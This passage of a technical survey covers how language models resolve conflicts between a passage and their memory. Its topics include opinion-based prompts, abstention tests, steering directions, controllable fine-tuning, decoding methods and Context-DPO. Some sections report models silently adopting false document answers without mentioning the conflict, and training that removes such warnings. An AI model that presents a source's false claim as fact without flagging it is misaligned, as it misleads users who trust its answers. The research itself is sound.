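In reading comprehension, rewording the prompt was about as effective as adding counterfactual demonstrations. The two effects overlap heavily, since adding the opinion wording and the instruction to a prompt that already had the demonstrations lowered the ratio by only another 4 points. GPT-3.5 gave the remembered answer to about 890 questions with the base prompt and to about 78 with the opinion wording, instruction and demonstrations combined.

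Ordinary demonstrations made the model much less faithful. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model can answer these examples without reading their passages, because Natural Questions consists mostly of facts about the world, and that this encourages it to skip the passage in the test question too. A similar thing happened in the KAFT experiments when the training data rewarded models for ignoring the text. Adding the opinion wording and the instruction to the ordinary demonstrations lowered the ratio from 53.3% to 29.3%, which was still worse than GPT-3.5's result with the reworded prompt and no examples. Developers often put a few true examples in a prompt to set the style of the answers, so this side effect is worth checking for.

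The gains were smaller in relation extraction, where combining the methods roughly halved the ratio, compared with a cut of more than 90% in reading comprehension. The opinion-based prompt did worse there than the instruction, and the attributed prompt did slightly worse than the unmodified prompt. The results may be weaker partly because a new relation does not always rule out the old one. Bill Gates could both work for Microsoft and have founded it, so a model that picks the remembered relation has not necessarily ignored the text.

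For Llama 2, wording alone lowered the ratio in reading comprehension from 44.6% to 15.1%, and adding counterfactual demonstrations lowered it to 5.2%. In relation extraction, the opinion wording and the instruction lowered the ratio only from 81.6% to 72.8%, while adding counterfactual demonstrations to the base prompt lowered it to 16.2%. A small model seems to need examples when the task is unfamiliar.

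Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with three smaller OpenAI models. The memorization ratio generally fell as size increased, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with KAFT. The comparison is rough because each model was tested only on questions it could answer from memory (121 for the smallest model and 2,773 for the largest), and because the smaller models belonged to an earlier release. On the full set of questions, the ratio rose with size because larger models remember more answers that can conflict with the passage.

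### Abstaining, and what it costs

A model that follows the passage should also notice when the passage doesn't contain the answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took 113 multiple-choice questions about the news from the RealTime QA dataset, each with documents from a web search, and added "I don't know" to the options. The documents contained the answers to 63 of the questions but not to the other 50.

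One question asks from which African country the runner Mo Farah was trafficked to the UK. The search returned a note about a gas campaigner at an environmental organization. GPT-3.5 chose Somalia with the base prompt and Somaliland with the instruction. With the opinion-based prompt it chose "I don't know", which is correct under this policy because the note attributed to Bob did not mention Mo Farah.

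GPT-3.5 abstained on 30.6% of the unanswerable questions with the base prompt and on 87.8% with both the opinion wording and the instruction. It answered every answerable question correctly under all the prompts.

The instruction alone also raised abstention, to 81.6%. APE had selected "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs", but this version of the prompt contained no such pairs, so the gain can hardly come from the instruction's literal meaning. Perhaps any reminder to use what is in the prompt is enough. The opinion-based prompt scored 83.3%, a lead of one question out of about 50, so the test gives little reason to prefer it to the instruction.

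Llama 2 paid a price. The demonstrations in this table are three news questions from a later period:

| Llama 2 prompt | Answerable questions correct | Abstained on unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 88.7% | 14.3% | 55.9% |
| Opinion plus instruction | 88.7% | 36.7% | 65.8% |
| Base, with demonstrations | 56.5% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Opinion plus instruction, with demonstrations | 43.5% | 91.8% | 64.9% |

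With demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 2 abstained on nearly every unanswerable question but got fewer than half of the answerable ones right. Its overall accuracy was no better than with the reworded prompt alone. The demonstrations seem to have made it more reluctant to answer in general, but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

The Brier score points the same way. It compares p, the probability that the model gives to "I don't know", with y, which is 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable:

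Brier score = average of (p − y)²

On a scale where a perfect model scores 0 and a model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 25, GPT-3.5 improved from 29.4 to 5.2 with the opinion wording and the instruction. Llama 2 improved only from 30.0 to 27.4, and to 26.0 with the demonstrations added. The smaller OpenAI models did no better with the opinion-based prompt than with the base prompt, and some did worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models with weak reading comprehension have low confidence on many answerable questions, and that the prompt makes them answer "I don't know" in those cases.

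### Passages that agree with memory

Zhou and colleagues tested whether prompts that make a model follow edited passages also make it worse at reading ordinary ones. They gave GPT-3.5 the same reading-comprehension questions with the original passages. It answered 92.1% correctly with the base prompt and 90.5% with the opinion wording and the instruction. With counterfactual demonstrations, the figures were 93.6% and 92.7%, so the false examples evidently did not reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

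This check covers only the easy case, in which passage and memory agree and either source gives the right answer. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that the passage is reliable and do not study how to verify it. Without that assumption, their best result, a rise from 59.0% to 90.9%, is an increase in how often GPT-3.5 adopts a false answer to a question it could have answered correctly by itself. Their experiments cannot show how a user would fare with a mix of true and false passages.

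### Does Bob change the question?

Zhou and colleagues explain the opinion-based prompt by analogy with people, who can answer a factual question from memory but must look at what someone said to report that person's opinion. They conclude that opinion questions make the model attend more to the passage.

Opinion-based prompts could work in two ways. They might make the model give the passage more weight as evidence of what is true. Or they might change the question to one about what the source thinks. If Bob said that Bosco headlined the show, then "Bosco" is the correct answer to what Bob thinks, however high a probability the model assigns to Lady Gaga having headlined it. Under the second explanation, there is no longer a knowledge conflict, and the answer reports the source's claim without endorsing it.

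Zhou and colleagues' experiments cannot settle the matter because their opinion-based prompt always changed both the passage and the question. A cleaner test would first add "Bob said" before the passage and leave the question alone, then reword only the question. Asking the model afterwards who really performed would also help. One of their results favors the second reading. The attributed prompt has no narrator and only adds "based on the given text", which also turns the question into one about the text. In reading comprehension, that phrase alone produced about three quarters of the opinion-based prompt's improvement.

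Better evidence comes from work that attributes a claim to a person but keeps the question factual. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts and stated a false alternative to each in 19 ways. The model might read "My brother believes the capital of France is London". It then answered two yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. A model counted as following the false claim only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London.

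Du and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that reports of someone's belief were among the least persuasive ways to state a claim. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were among the most persuasive. If naming a narrator made models more likely to adopt a claim, belief reports should have been more persuasive. The comparison with "Bob said" prompts isn't exact, since Du and colleagues used single sentences, and "believes" may suggest more doubt than "said".

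Other studies also give little reason to think an unknown individual is a persuasive source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models object less to a false statement when the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. In one experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 9 of 13 models preferred information from institutions, while naming an individual as the source had varying effects.

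Models are also fairly good at reporting another person's belief when they have reason to think it false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested this with statements about what a person called James or Mary believes, and models answered correctly about 80.7% of the time when the belief was false. Accuracy was only 54.4% when the false belief was the user's, often because models corrected the fact instead of answering the question about the belief. Opinion-based prompts include a third person, which seems to make it easier for a model to distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

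Taken together, the evidence suggests that the prompt works mostly by changing the question, although nobody has tested this directly with the original templates.

### A report that reads like an assertion

For some tasks, such as summarizing a lease, the user wants a report of what the text says. Such a report is misleading when software asks for Bob's opinion in a hidden prompt and shows the user only the answer, "Bosco". The user asked who performed at the Super Bowl and never saw any mention of Bob, so they will naturally take the answer as a statement of fact.

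Models can drop the attribution even when the software doesn't remove it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes this problem in tests of tools that answer questions about documents. Concerns that a news article had quoted from a source appeared in the answers as the model's own claims.

Current models also tend not to mention it when a document contradicts what they learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly from memory. Each question came with a document supporting a wrong option, and the model had to write a short justification before choosing. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict.

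The most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call silent adoption, in which the model follows the document and gives no sign that anything is wrong. In flagged adoption, the model still gives the document's answer but warns the reader of the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict noticeably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so in some cases of silent adoption the model had already written down the problem but left it out of the justification.

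Zhou and colleagues wanted bare answers, which leave little room to warn that the context contradicts what the model remembers. Such a warning would also worsen their main score, because their software checked whether a response contained the remembered answer and whether it contained the substituted one. A response such as "Bosco, according to Bob, though it was really Lady Gaga" would count once for each, so a model that always answered this way would have a memorization ratio of 50%. Yet for most users this kind of response is the best one available. A developer who uses the opinion-based prompt can restore the attribution, but not the warning, by adding the source afterwards, as in "According to the retrieved page, Bosco". KAFT's "(from context)" label also identifies the source of the answer.

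### Tests on newer models

The opinion-based prompt has worked less well on a newer model. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, tested whether GPT-4o abstains when its context lacks the answer. They collected 331 questions and answers about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore, and removed near-duplicates so that each answer appeared only once. For each question, they withheld its own entry, so GPT-4o should always have declined to answer. They gave the model either all the other entries or the five most similar ones. In a variation on the second method, a model first guessed answers, and the software looked for entries similar to the guesses.

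The basic prompt told the model to cite a fact, or to write "no citation" if none was relevant. The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context, to use no outside knowledge, and to reply "I don't know" if it found no clear answer. The opinion-based prompt told it to answer as if it were a person whose opinions the context described. These are the rates at which GPT-4o abstained:

| Entries in the prompt | Basic | Opinion-based | Conservative |
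|---|---|---|---|
| All the others | 26.6% | 32.0% | 49.2% |
| Five most similar to the question | 40.2% | 38.4% | 60.7% |
| Five most similar to guessed answers | 39.0% | 39.3% | 60.1% |

With retrieved entries, the opinion-based prompt did no better than the basic one. Plain instructions to stay within the context did far better than either, and still failed on at least 39% of the questions. Those failures matter, because GPT-4o knew little about these subjects. When it did answer under the opinion-based prompt, its answer was fully or mostly right only 25% to 28% of the time. (The text of the paper also credits this prompt with 47.1% abstention when there is no context at all, but the results include no such run.)

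This is a weaker version of the original idea. Foo and colleagues put the role-play in the general instructions and left each question as it was, so the model never had to say what Bob thought about pension rules. If the original works by changing the question, it makes sense that this version achieved less. Their basic prompt, unlike that of Zhou and colleagues, also let the model decline to answer, which made it harder to improve on. The result is better evidence about what prompts developers should write today than about why the 2023 prompt worked.

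When the document does contain an answer, current models readily give it, even if it is wrong. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document that named a plausible wrong answer. The eight count Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice each, with extended reasoning on and off. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer between 95.0% and 99.0% of the time, averaging 97.8%. None of them gave the true answer in the remaining cases.

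Half of the questions were about very obscure subjects, where the models may have had no remembered answer to set aside. But the other half were about famous subjects, and no model resisted the document there either. In another condition, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. This instruction was harder to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, frequently still gave the document's answer with high confidence.

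GPT-4o was among the eight, so its compliance was at least 95%. In *FaithEval*, under a similar instruction, the same model followed the passage less than half the time. The difference in the false claims probably accounts for much of the gap. Jeripity Venkata swapped one name for another of the same kind, while Ming and colleagues used passages arguing, for example, that wood is magnetic. Luo and colleagues also tested models on the *FaithEval* questions and found that they accepted its documents less often than any others in the tests. An instruction to use only the document evidently works best when the document is believable, so false documents do the most damage when they are believable.

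A document that lacks the answer poses a different problem. On the Singapore questions, GPT-4o often answered when it should have abstained, using five related entries about the same government scheme. The difficulty seems to come from text that is close to the subject. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models on 125 questions, using facts from the Wikidata database. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. When the prompt contained no facts, the models scored 0.299 if they were free to use their own knowledge but only 0.035 if told to use only the provided facts. With the same strict instruction and facts about an unrelated question, they scored 0.005. So the models largely stopped answering from memory when they had nothing useful to read.

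### When the answer format distorts the comparison

Canedo also wanted to know how much the strict prompt hurts performance when the facts in it are correct, but found that the experiment could not measure this. The strict prompt asked for a reply beginning with "Answer:", followed by the supporting facts. The permissive prompt, which let the model combine the facts with its own knowledge, specified no format, so the models mostly replied in ordinary prose. The scoring software looked for a line beginning with "Answer:" and, if it found none, tried to extract the answer from the free text.

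The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with this second step switched on and to raise it by 0.039 with the step switched off. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same replies. The second step had rescued 76 answers, all written under the permissive prompt. Canedo declined to report either number as the effect of the instruction, and retracted an earlier finding that facts from the database made answers to complex questions worse. That earlier comparison had given the strict prompt to the models with facts and a freer prompt to the models without them.

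The 2023 results have the same problem. Besides checking whether a response contained the right answer, Zhou and colleagues reported exact match, which requires the response to be the answer and nothing else. With the base prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the edited passage's answer 59.0% of the time but scored 6.2% on exact match, presumably because it usually replied in full sentences. Counterfactual demonstrations raised the first figure to 86.9% and the second to 80.2%. Exact match overstates the gain in faithfulness, because most of its 13-fold increase came from the model learning to give short answers.

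This is even clearer with the unedited passages, where the content of the answers hardly changed. Adding the opinion wording and the instruction lowered the share of responses that contained the right answer from 92.1% to 90.5%, but raised exact match from 11.1% to 57.2%. A developer who looked only at exact match would think the new prompt had made the model five times as accurate.

According to Canedo, a fair comparison of two prompts needs a scoring method that works equally well for both styles of reply, and both prompts must ask for the same format. If a prompt adds both a restriction and a format, the experiment must also test each one separately. Checking whether the answer appears anywhere in the response is less sensitive to reply style than exact match, so the memorization ratios of Zhou and colleagues are more reliable than their exact-match scores. However, their templates never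 specified a format, and their demonstrations changed both the style of the replies and the source of the answers.

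## Fine-tuning a model to obey a stated choice of source

Current models nearly always comply when a prompt tells them to answer from a document, but Jeripity Venkata found them less reliable when told to answer from their own knowledge. Minder and colleagues trained models to obey both kinds of instruction, an approach they call controllable context sensitivity. It lets the user pick the source for each question, whereas KAFT builds one order of priority into the model.

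### One passage, two instructions

Each pair of question and passage appears twice in training, with a different instruction each time. In one example, the passage describes Bamako as the capital of Lima, and the model has to complete the phrase "Bamako, the capital of". The target is "Lima" if the prompt contains "Only consider the context in answering the query" and "Mali" if it contains "Ignore the context in answering the query". Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, the model has to use the instruction to get both right.

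Write q for the question, c for the passage, a(q, c) for the answer the passage supports and a(q) for the true answer. The training targets are:

q + c + "only consider the context" → a(q, c)

q + c + "ignore the context" → a(q)

Minder and colleagues score the result by pair accuracy. For N pairs of question and passage,

PairAcc = (1/N) × Σ [answer under "consider" = a(q, c)] × [answer under "ignore" = a(q)]

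Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A model that always follows the passage gets 1 in the first bracket and 0 in the second, so every product is 0 and its pair accuracy is 0%. Its ordinary accuracy on the same prompts would be 50%. A model that knew both answers but picked between them at random would have a pair accuracy of about 25%.

Pair accuracy also depends on which facts the model has learned. If the true answer is "Ukraine" but the model has learned "Moldova", it gets no credit even when it follows the instruction. A low score can therefore mean that the model didn't follow the instruction or that it hadn't learned the fact.

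### Fine-tuning compared with demonstrations

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 2,048 examples, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands used for KAFT. They changed only the attention components, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. For comparison, they put ten examples from the same training set into the prompt without fine-tuning the model.

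The training data came from Fakepedia, a dataset of paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false answers to questions about 23 kinds of fact, such as capitals and manufacturers. Two other test sets differed more from the training data. One requires an extra step of reasoning. For example, if London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, which country is Tunis in? The other uses arithmetic with altered numbers. Given "5 = 9", a model should evaluate (5 + 1)/2 as 5 if it follows the context and 3 if it relies on memory.

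| Model | Questions like those in training | Extra reasoning step | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | about 90% | slightly lower | much lower |
| Llama 3.1, ten demonstrations | about 88% | much lower | much lower |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 85% to 95% | much lower | much lower |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 85% to 95% | about the same | similar to Llama 3.1 |

Fine-tuning gives Llama almost no benefit on familiar questions. It helps more when the questions need an extra step, but even then the benefit depends on the model, since Mistral lost much of its accuracy on these questions despite the training.

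Some of the drop in arithmetic probably has little to do with choosing a source. Minder and colleagues found that models follow the context better when the context states the final answer, as in "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it changes part of the calculation, as in "5 + 1 = 8". In the second case, a model can choose the right source and still miscalculate the answer.

They also tried replacing the instruction with a number, "Context weight: 1" or "Context weight: 0". Llama models trained on the numbers followed the written instructions well, but models trained on the written instructions did poorly with the numbers. Mistral again did worse than the others. Chat models have seen many written instructions before this training and presumably no context weights, so plain language seems the safer choice for a system whose prompts may later change.

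### How Minder and colleagues found the switch

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. After each one, the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for every position in the prompt. The vector at the last position determines the next word. Minder and colleagues wanted to know whether some part of it records which source to use. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took two prompts that differed only in the instruction, both with the statement that London is the capital of France. They ran the "ignore" prompt and saved what the attention components wrote at the last position.
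2. They ran the "consider" prompt and overwrote the attention outputs in some layers with the saved ones. If the answer changed from "London" to "Paris", those layers carried something the choice depended on. A search over different ranges found that layers 12 to 16 were enough to switch the answer in either direction.
3. They checked whether these layers held the answer itself. When they switched the model toward the passage, the passage's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to settle which source to use, and later layers bring in the answer.
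4. They searched the vector after layer 16 for a single direction u that could do the same job. With the model's parameters frozen, they adjusted u until swapping only the part of the vector that lies along u would switch the answer.
5. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set that part by hand.

If h is the vector after layer 16 and u has length 1, the last step is:

h_new = h − (u · h)u + s·u

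The middle term removes the vector's existing component along u, and the last term replaces it with the chosen value s. The rest of the vector is unchanged. Minder and colleagues used s = 6 to steer the model toward the passage and s = −6 toward memory.

With no instruction in the prompt, this gave the fine-tuned Llama a pair accuracy of 83%. In this comparison, the same model scored 95% when the prompt included the instruction. Setting one number in one layer therefore reproduced most, but not all, of the instruction's effect.

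### What the fine-tuning seems to add

The same direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning. The ordinary chat version of Llama, which had never seen an example of the task, reached 73% when Minder and colleagues set s by hand, far above its score with only the written instruction. The base model, which has had no chatbot training, beat even the steered fine-tuned model when it was steered along the direction and given ten demonstrations in the prompt. Without demonstrations it scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions.

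So the chat model could already switch between its sources before the fine-tuning. The training seems mainly to teach it to switch according to the instruction, which would also explain why 2,048 examples were enough. The activations fit this explanation. Minder and colleagues measured how far apart the two instructions pushed the value along u in different versions of Llama, and this distance correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908. For Gemma and Mistral, each with its own direction, the correlation was above 0.87.

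One exception to this account is that steering had little effect on a base model fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because its parameters had moved furthest from those of the model in which Minder and colleagues found u.

### A direction learned from conflicts alone

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without any fine-tuning or instructions about sources. They ran each question alone, then again after a passage supporting a wrong answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They averaged the final vectors in each condition and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction v points toward memory, and steering adds a multiple of it at one layer:

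h_new = h + αv

A positive α favors memory and a negative one favors the passage. Lou and colleagues compared this with the method of Minder and colleagues on NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions passages edited by entity substitution. The figures are the percentage of responses that gave only the desired answer:

| Model | Toward memory: no steering | Minder | Lou | Toward the passage: no steering | Minder | Lou |
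|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

The simpler method did better in every case, but neither method reliably switches models between sources on these passages. Pair accuracy can't exceed the lower of a model's two scores, so Llama's could be at most 55.5% here. Steering fails altogether on some questions. After reading that George V Coast is in Africa, one model kept answering "Africa" at every steering strength tested, although it had learned the correct answer, Antarctica.

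When Lou and colleagues applied the direction they had learned on NQ-Swap to Llama on other conflict datasets, its effect varied. On ParaConflict, where fluent paragraphs support the false answer, the share of remembered answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9%. On CounterFact, which uses short false statements, it rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%.

They also steered models toward the context in tests of retrieval, long conversations and instruction-following. All four models improved on all seven test sets, though often by only a point or two. Llama's largest gain, from 62% to 82%, was on the RGB retrieval test, which counted the false answers in the documents as correct, so the higher score means Llama gave those false answers more often.

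Steering can also lower accuracy when there is no conflict. On questions that the models had all answered correctly with no conflicting passage, steering toward memory lowered accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset, and steering toward the passage lowered it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. A developer would want to steer only when there is a conflict, which requires some way of detecting one.

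### Does the model itself use such a direction?

Steering shows that a change along some direction can alter the answer, but not that the model relies on this direction when nobody interferes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this reliance for a related signal, how authoritative a claim sounds. Their prompts said either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple.

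Shih and colleagues measured the average difference between the activations for the two wordings. Adding four times that difference to the "rumor" prompts made Qwen2.5 7B follow the false claim 76% of the time, up from 14%. Because this is a larger change than the wording itself ever produces, they also ran a fairer test, swapping the values that occurred naturally in the two prompts at eight layers. This reproduced 68% of the wording's effect in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The direction of the difference therefore contributes to the model's choice, but other factors do too.

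The direction was also fairly specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap between the two wordings, while one learned from the color questions closed only 9%. Lou and colleagues found much better transfer in some tests, possibly because they chose the strength that worked best instead of using natural values. A strong enough push may change the answer even along a direction the model hardly uses on that task. Shih and colleagues did not test instructions to use or ignore the context, so their results don't contradict those of Minder and colleagues. But their results are a reason to doubt that one direction handles every choice between context and memory.

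Steering a model toward its memory may also be harder than steering it toward the context. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) steered three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A strength of 3 made the models copy from the context, but making them answer from memory again required a strength of 30. Steering back to memory worked only when applied at the position of the false answer in the prompt, and it made the output less fluent. Lou and colleagues used fairly similar strengths in both directions for Llama 3.1 8B, so the difficulty may be limited to small models or to the method Farahani and colleagues used.

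### Strict requests and truth-seeking requests

Users who doubt a document rarely want the model to ignore it completely, so Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, distinguish two other requests. In a strict request, the user tells the model to answer only from the context. In a truth request, the user warns that the context may be misleading and asks the model to prioritize the factually correct answer.

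The truth request did little to stop false passages from misleading the models. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly with no passage, but only 42.0% when given a false passage and the truth request. Jin and colleagues address this with intent-guided decoding, which changes how the model picks each word and requires no training.

The software computes the probability of the next word in three ways. One uses the user's own prompt, one uses the most relevant part of the passage with an instruction to follow it, and one uses no passage at all, averaged over three wordings of the prompt. It then combines them:

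p_final ∝ p_user × (p_context / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ moves the answer toward the passage and a negative λ moves it toward memory. Suppose the model gives "Brazil" a probability of 60% and "Ukraine" 30% with the user's prompt, 90% and 5% with the passage alone, and 5% and 90% from memory alone. With λ = −0.5, the weight for Brazil is 0.6 × 18^(−0.5) = 0.14 and the weight for Ukraine is 0.3 × 18^(0.5) = 1.27. If we ignore all other words, the probability of "Ukraine" is then about 90%.

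When context and memory roughly agree, λ stays at or near zero. When they disagree, its sign depends on the request and on how confident the model is in each source, measured by how concentrated the probabilities are. The settings Jin and colleagues chose imply that, under a truth request, the context is favored only if its confidence is more than 7/3 times that of memory. Under a strict request, memory is favored only if its confidence is more than nine times that of the context. The software also reduces the size of λ when the favored source looks unreliable, for example when the three memory prompts give different answers.

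Before all this, the software checks whether to return the remembered answer directly. It does so if the memory prompts mostly produce the same answer and make it at least three times as likely as the passage's, and if the user's prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer.

These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B, with "guided" for intent-guided decoding. Under a strict request, the passage's answer counts as correct, and under a truth request the true answer does:

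| Test set | Passage | No passage | Truth request, plain | Truth request, guided | Strict request, plain | Strict request, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | true | 37.2% | 74.2% | 70.8% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| TriviaQA | true | 65.6% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| SQuAD | true | 31.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| ConflictBank | false | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% | 84.4% | 89.2% |
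| NQ-Swap | false | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| CounterFact | false | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Across the five models tested, the rate at which models adopted false answers when asked for the truth fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. Accuracy rose most for Qwen3 32B on CounterFact, by 65.4 points.

Whether the method is worth using depends on how often passages are false. Under the truth request, Qwen2.5 14B lost an average of 4.8 points with true passages and gained 43.9 with false ones. If those averages held in practice, the method would help overall only when more than about one passage in ten was false. The same calculation gives thresholds of roughly 5% to 15% for the other models. The actual thresholds may be higher, because the method can recover only facts stored in the model, and the tests with false passages mostly use facts that models recall reliably. The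 method also needs five next-word predictions for each word instead of one.

### When the user can't tell which source is right

Telling a model which source to use works well when the task determines the best source, as when someone asks what a lease says. For a drug dose found online, the best source depends on whether the page is correct, which is usually what the user is trying to find out.

Even perfect obedience improves accuracy little in such cases. Suppose 90% of passages are right, the model's memory is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A user who always chose the passage would get 90% of answers right, while one who always knew which source to pick would get 1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 96%. The switch therefore adds at most 6 points over always choosing the passage, and only for a user who can spot false passages.

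Telling a model to rely on the right source can still lower its accuracy. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests six models with an ordinary prompt and with one that tells them to stay faithful to the context. When the passage supported the true answer, the faithfulness prompt lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

A developer could ask a controllable model each question under both instructions and show the user both answers when they differ, much as Neeman and colleagues' model gives both in one reply. The user would then learn of the conflict but still have to resolve it.

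Models without special training are not good at judging when to defer to context. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics, along with a claim from a user or a document. When a model was wrong and the claim was right, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the dataset. When the model was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its own answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

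## Preference and reinforcement training for following the passage

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model the answer it should give, but not the one it should avoid. In a knowledge conflict, the answer to avoid is usually easy to identify because it is the one the model would give from memory. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to favor a response that follows a counterfactual passage over one that gives the true fact.

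### Building the pairs

The method needs facts that models are likely to remember. Bi and colleagues selected about 5,000 well-known people, places and works from the most visited Wikipedia pages and collected 30,295 facts about them from Wikidata, such as Kyiv's location in Europe. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words around each fact. Software then replaced the answer with another of the same type, so one passage correctly describes Kyiv as the capital of Ukraine but places it in South America.

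This kind of editing is still clumsy. In a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the software changed India to the United States and produced the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because it treated the word "in" as an abbreviation of India.

The resulting dataset, ConFiQA, has three sets of 6,000 questions. One set asks about a single edited fact. The other two require two to four steps of reasoning, with a false fact at one step or at every step. One question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship. The passage makes Moore an American and names Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as US president. Templates turn the facts into two responses:

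- The faithful response says that Moore is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state is Željko Komšić, so the answer is Željko Komšić.
- The memory-based response, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", says that Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III, so the answer is Charles III.

Neither response in these pairs mentions the conflict, so training on them cannot teach a model to warn the reader about it and may teach it not to. Before training, Llama 3 8B responded to one edited passage that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote *The Silmarillion*, "not Hikaru Nakamura". After training, it named Nakamura as the author without comment.

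### The DPO loss, term by term

Write x for the prompt, which contains the passage and the question, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. DPO uses two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, π_θ, while the other, π_ref, stays fixed as a reference. The software compares how probable each response is under the two copies:

r_w = π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)

r_l = π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)

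A ratio of 1 means that training has not changed the response's probability, and a ratio of 2 means that the response has become twice as probable. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)

The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has moved the model from the rejected response toward the preferred one. The number β scales this difference. A larger β means a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss, so the model tends to stay closer to the reference. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

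Here is an invented example for the passage that places Kyiv in South America:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv is in South America (preferred) | 2% | 20% | 10 | 2.30 |
| Kyiv is in Europe (rejected) | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | −2.30 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.69. After training, with β = 0.1, it is:

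L = −log σ(0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30)) = −log σ(0.46) = −log 0.61 = 0.49

The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it would also be 0.49 if the preferred response had fallen from 2% to 1% and the rejected one from 40% to 0.2%. DPO can therefore suppress the remembered answer without making the passage's answer likely, which is another reason not to rely on the memorization ratio alone. The same loss can also train a model to resist false passages if the two responses are swapped, and other researchers have used it that way.

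### What Context-DPO changed

Bi and colleagues trained four open chat models. They compared the results with the opinion-based prompt of Zhou and colleagues and with supervised fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone. These are the percentages of ConFiQA responses that gave the passage's answer and not the true one:

| Model | One question, one false fact: untrained | Opinion-based prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | False fact at every step: untrained | DPO |
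|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

DPO did best in every case. The improvements the paper highlights, from 35% to 280%, are relative to the starting scores. The largest was for Qwen2, which started at 10% on the hardest set.

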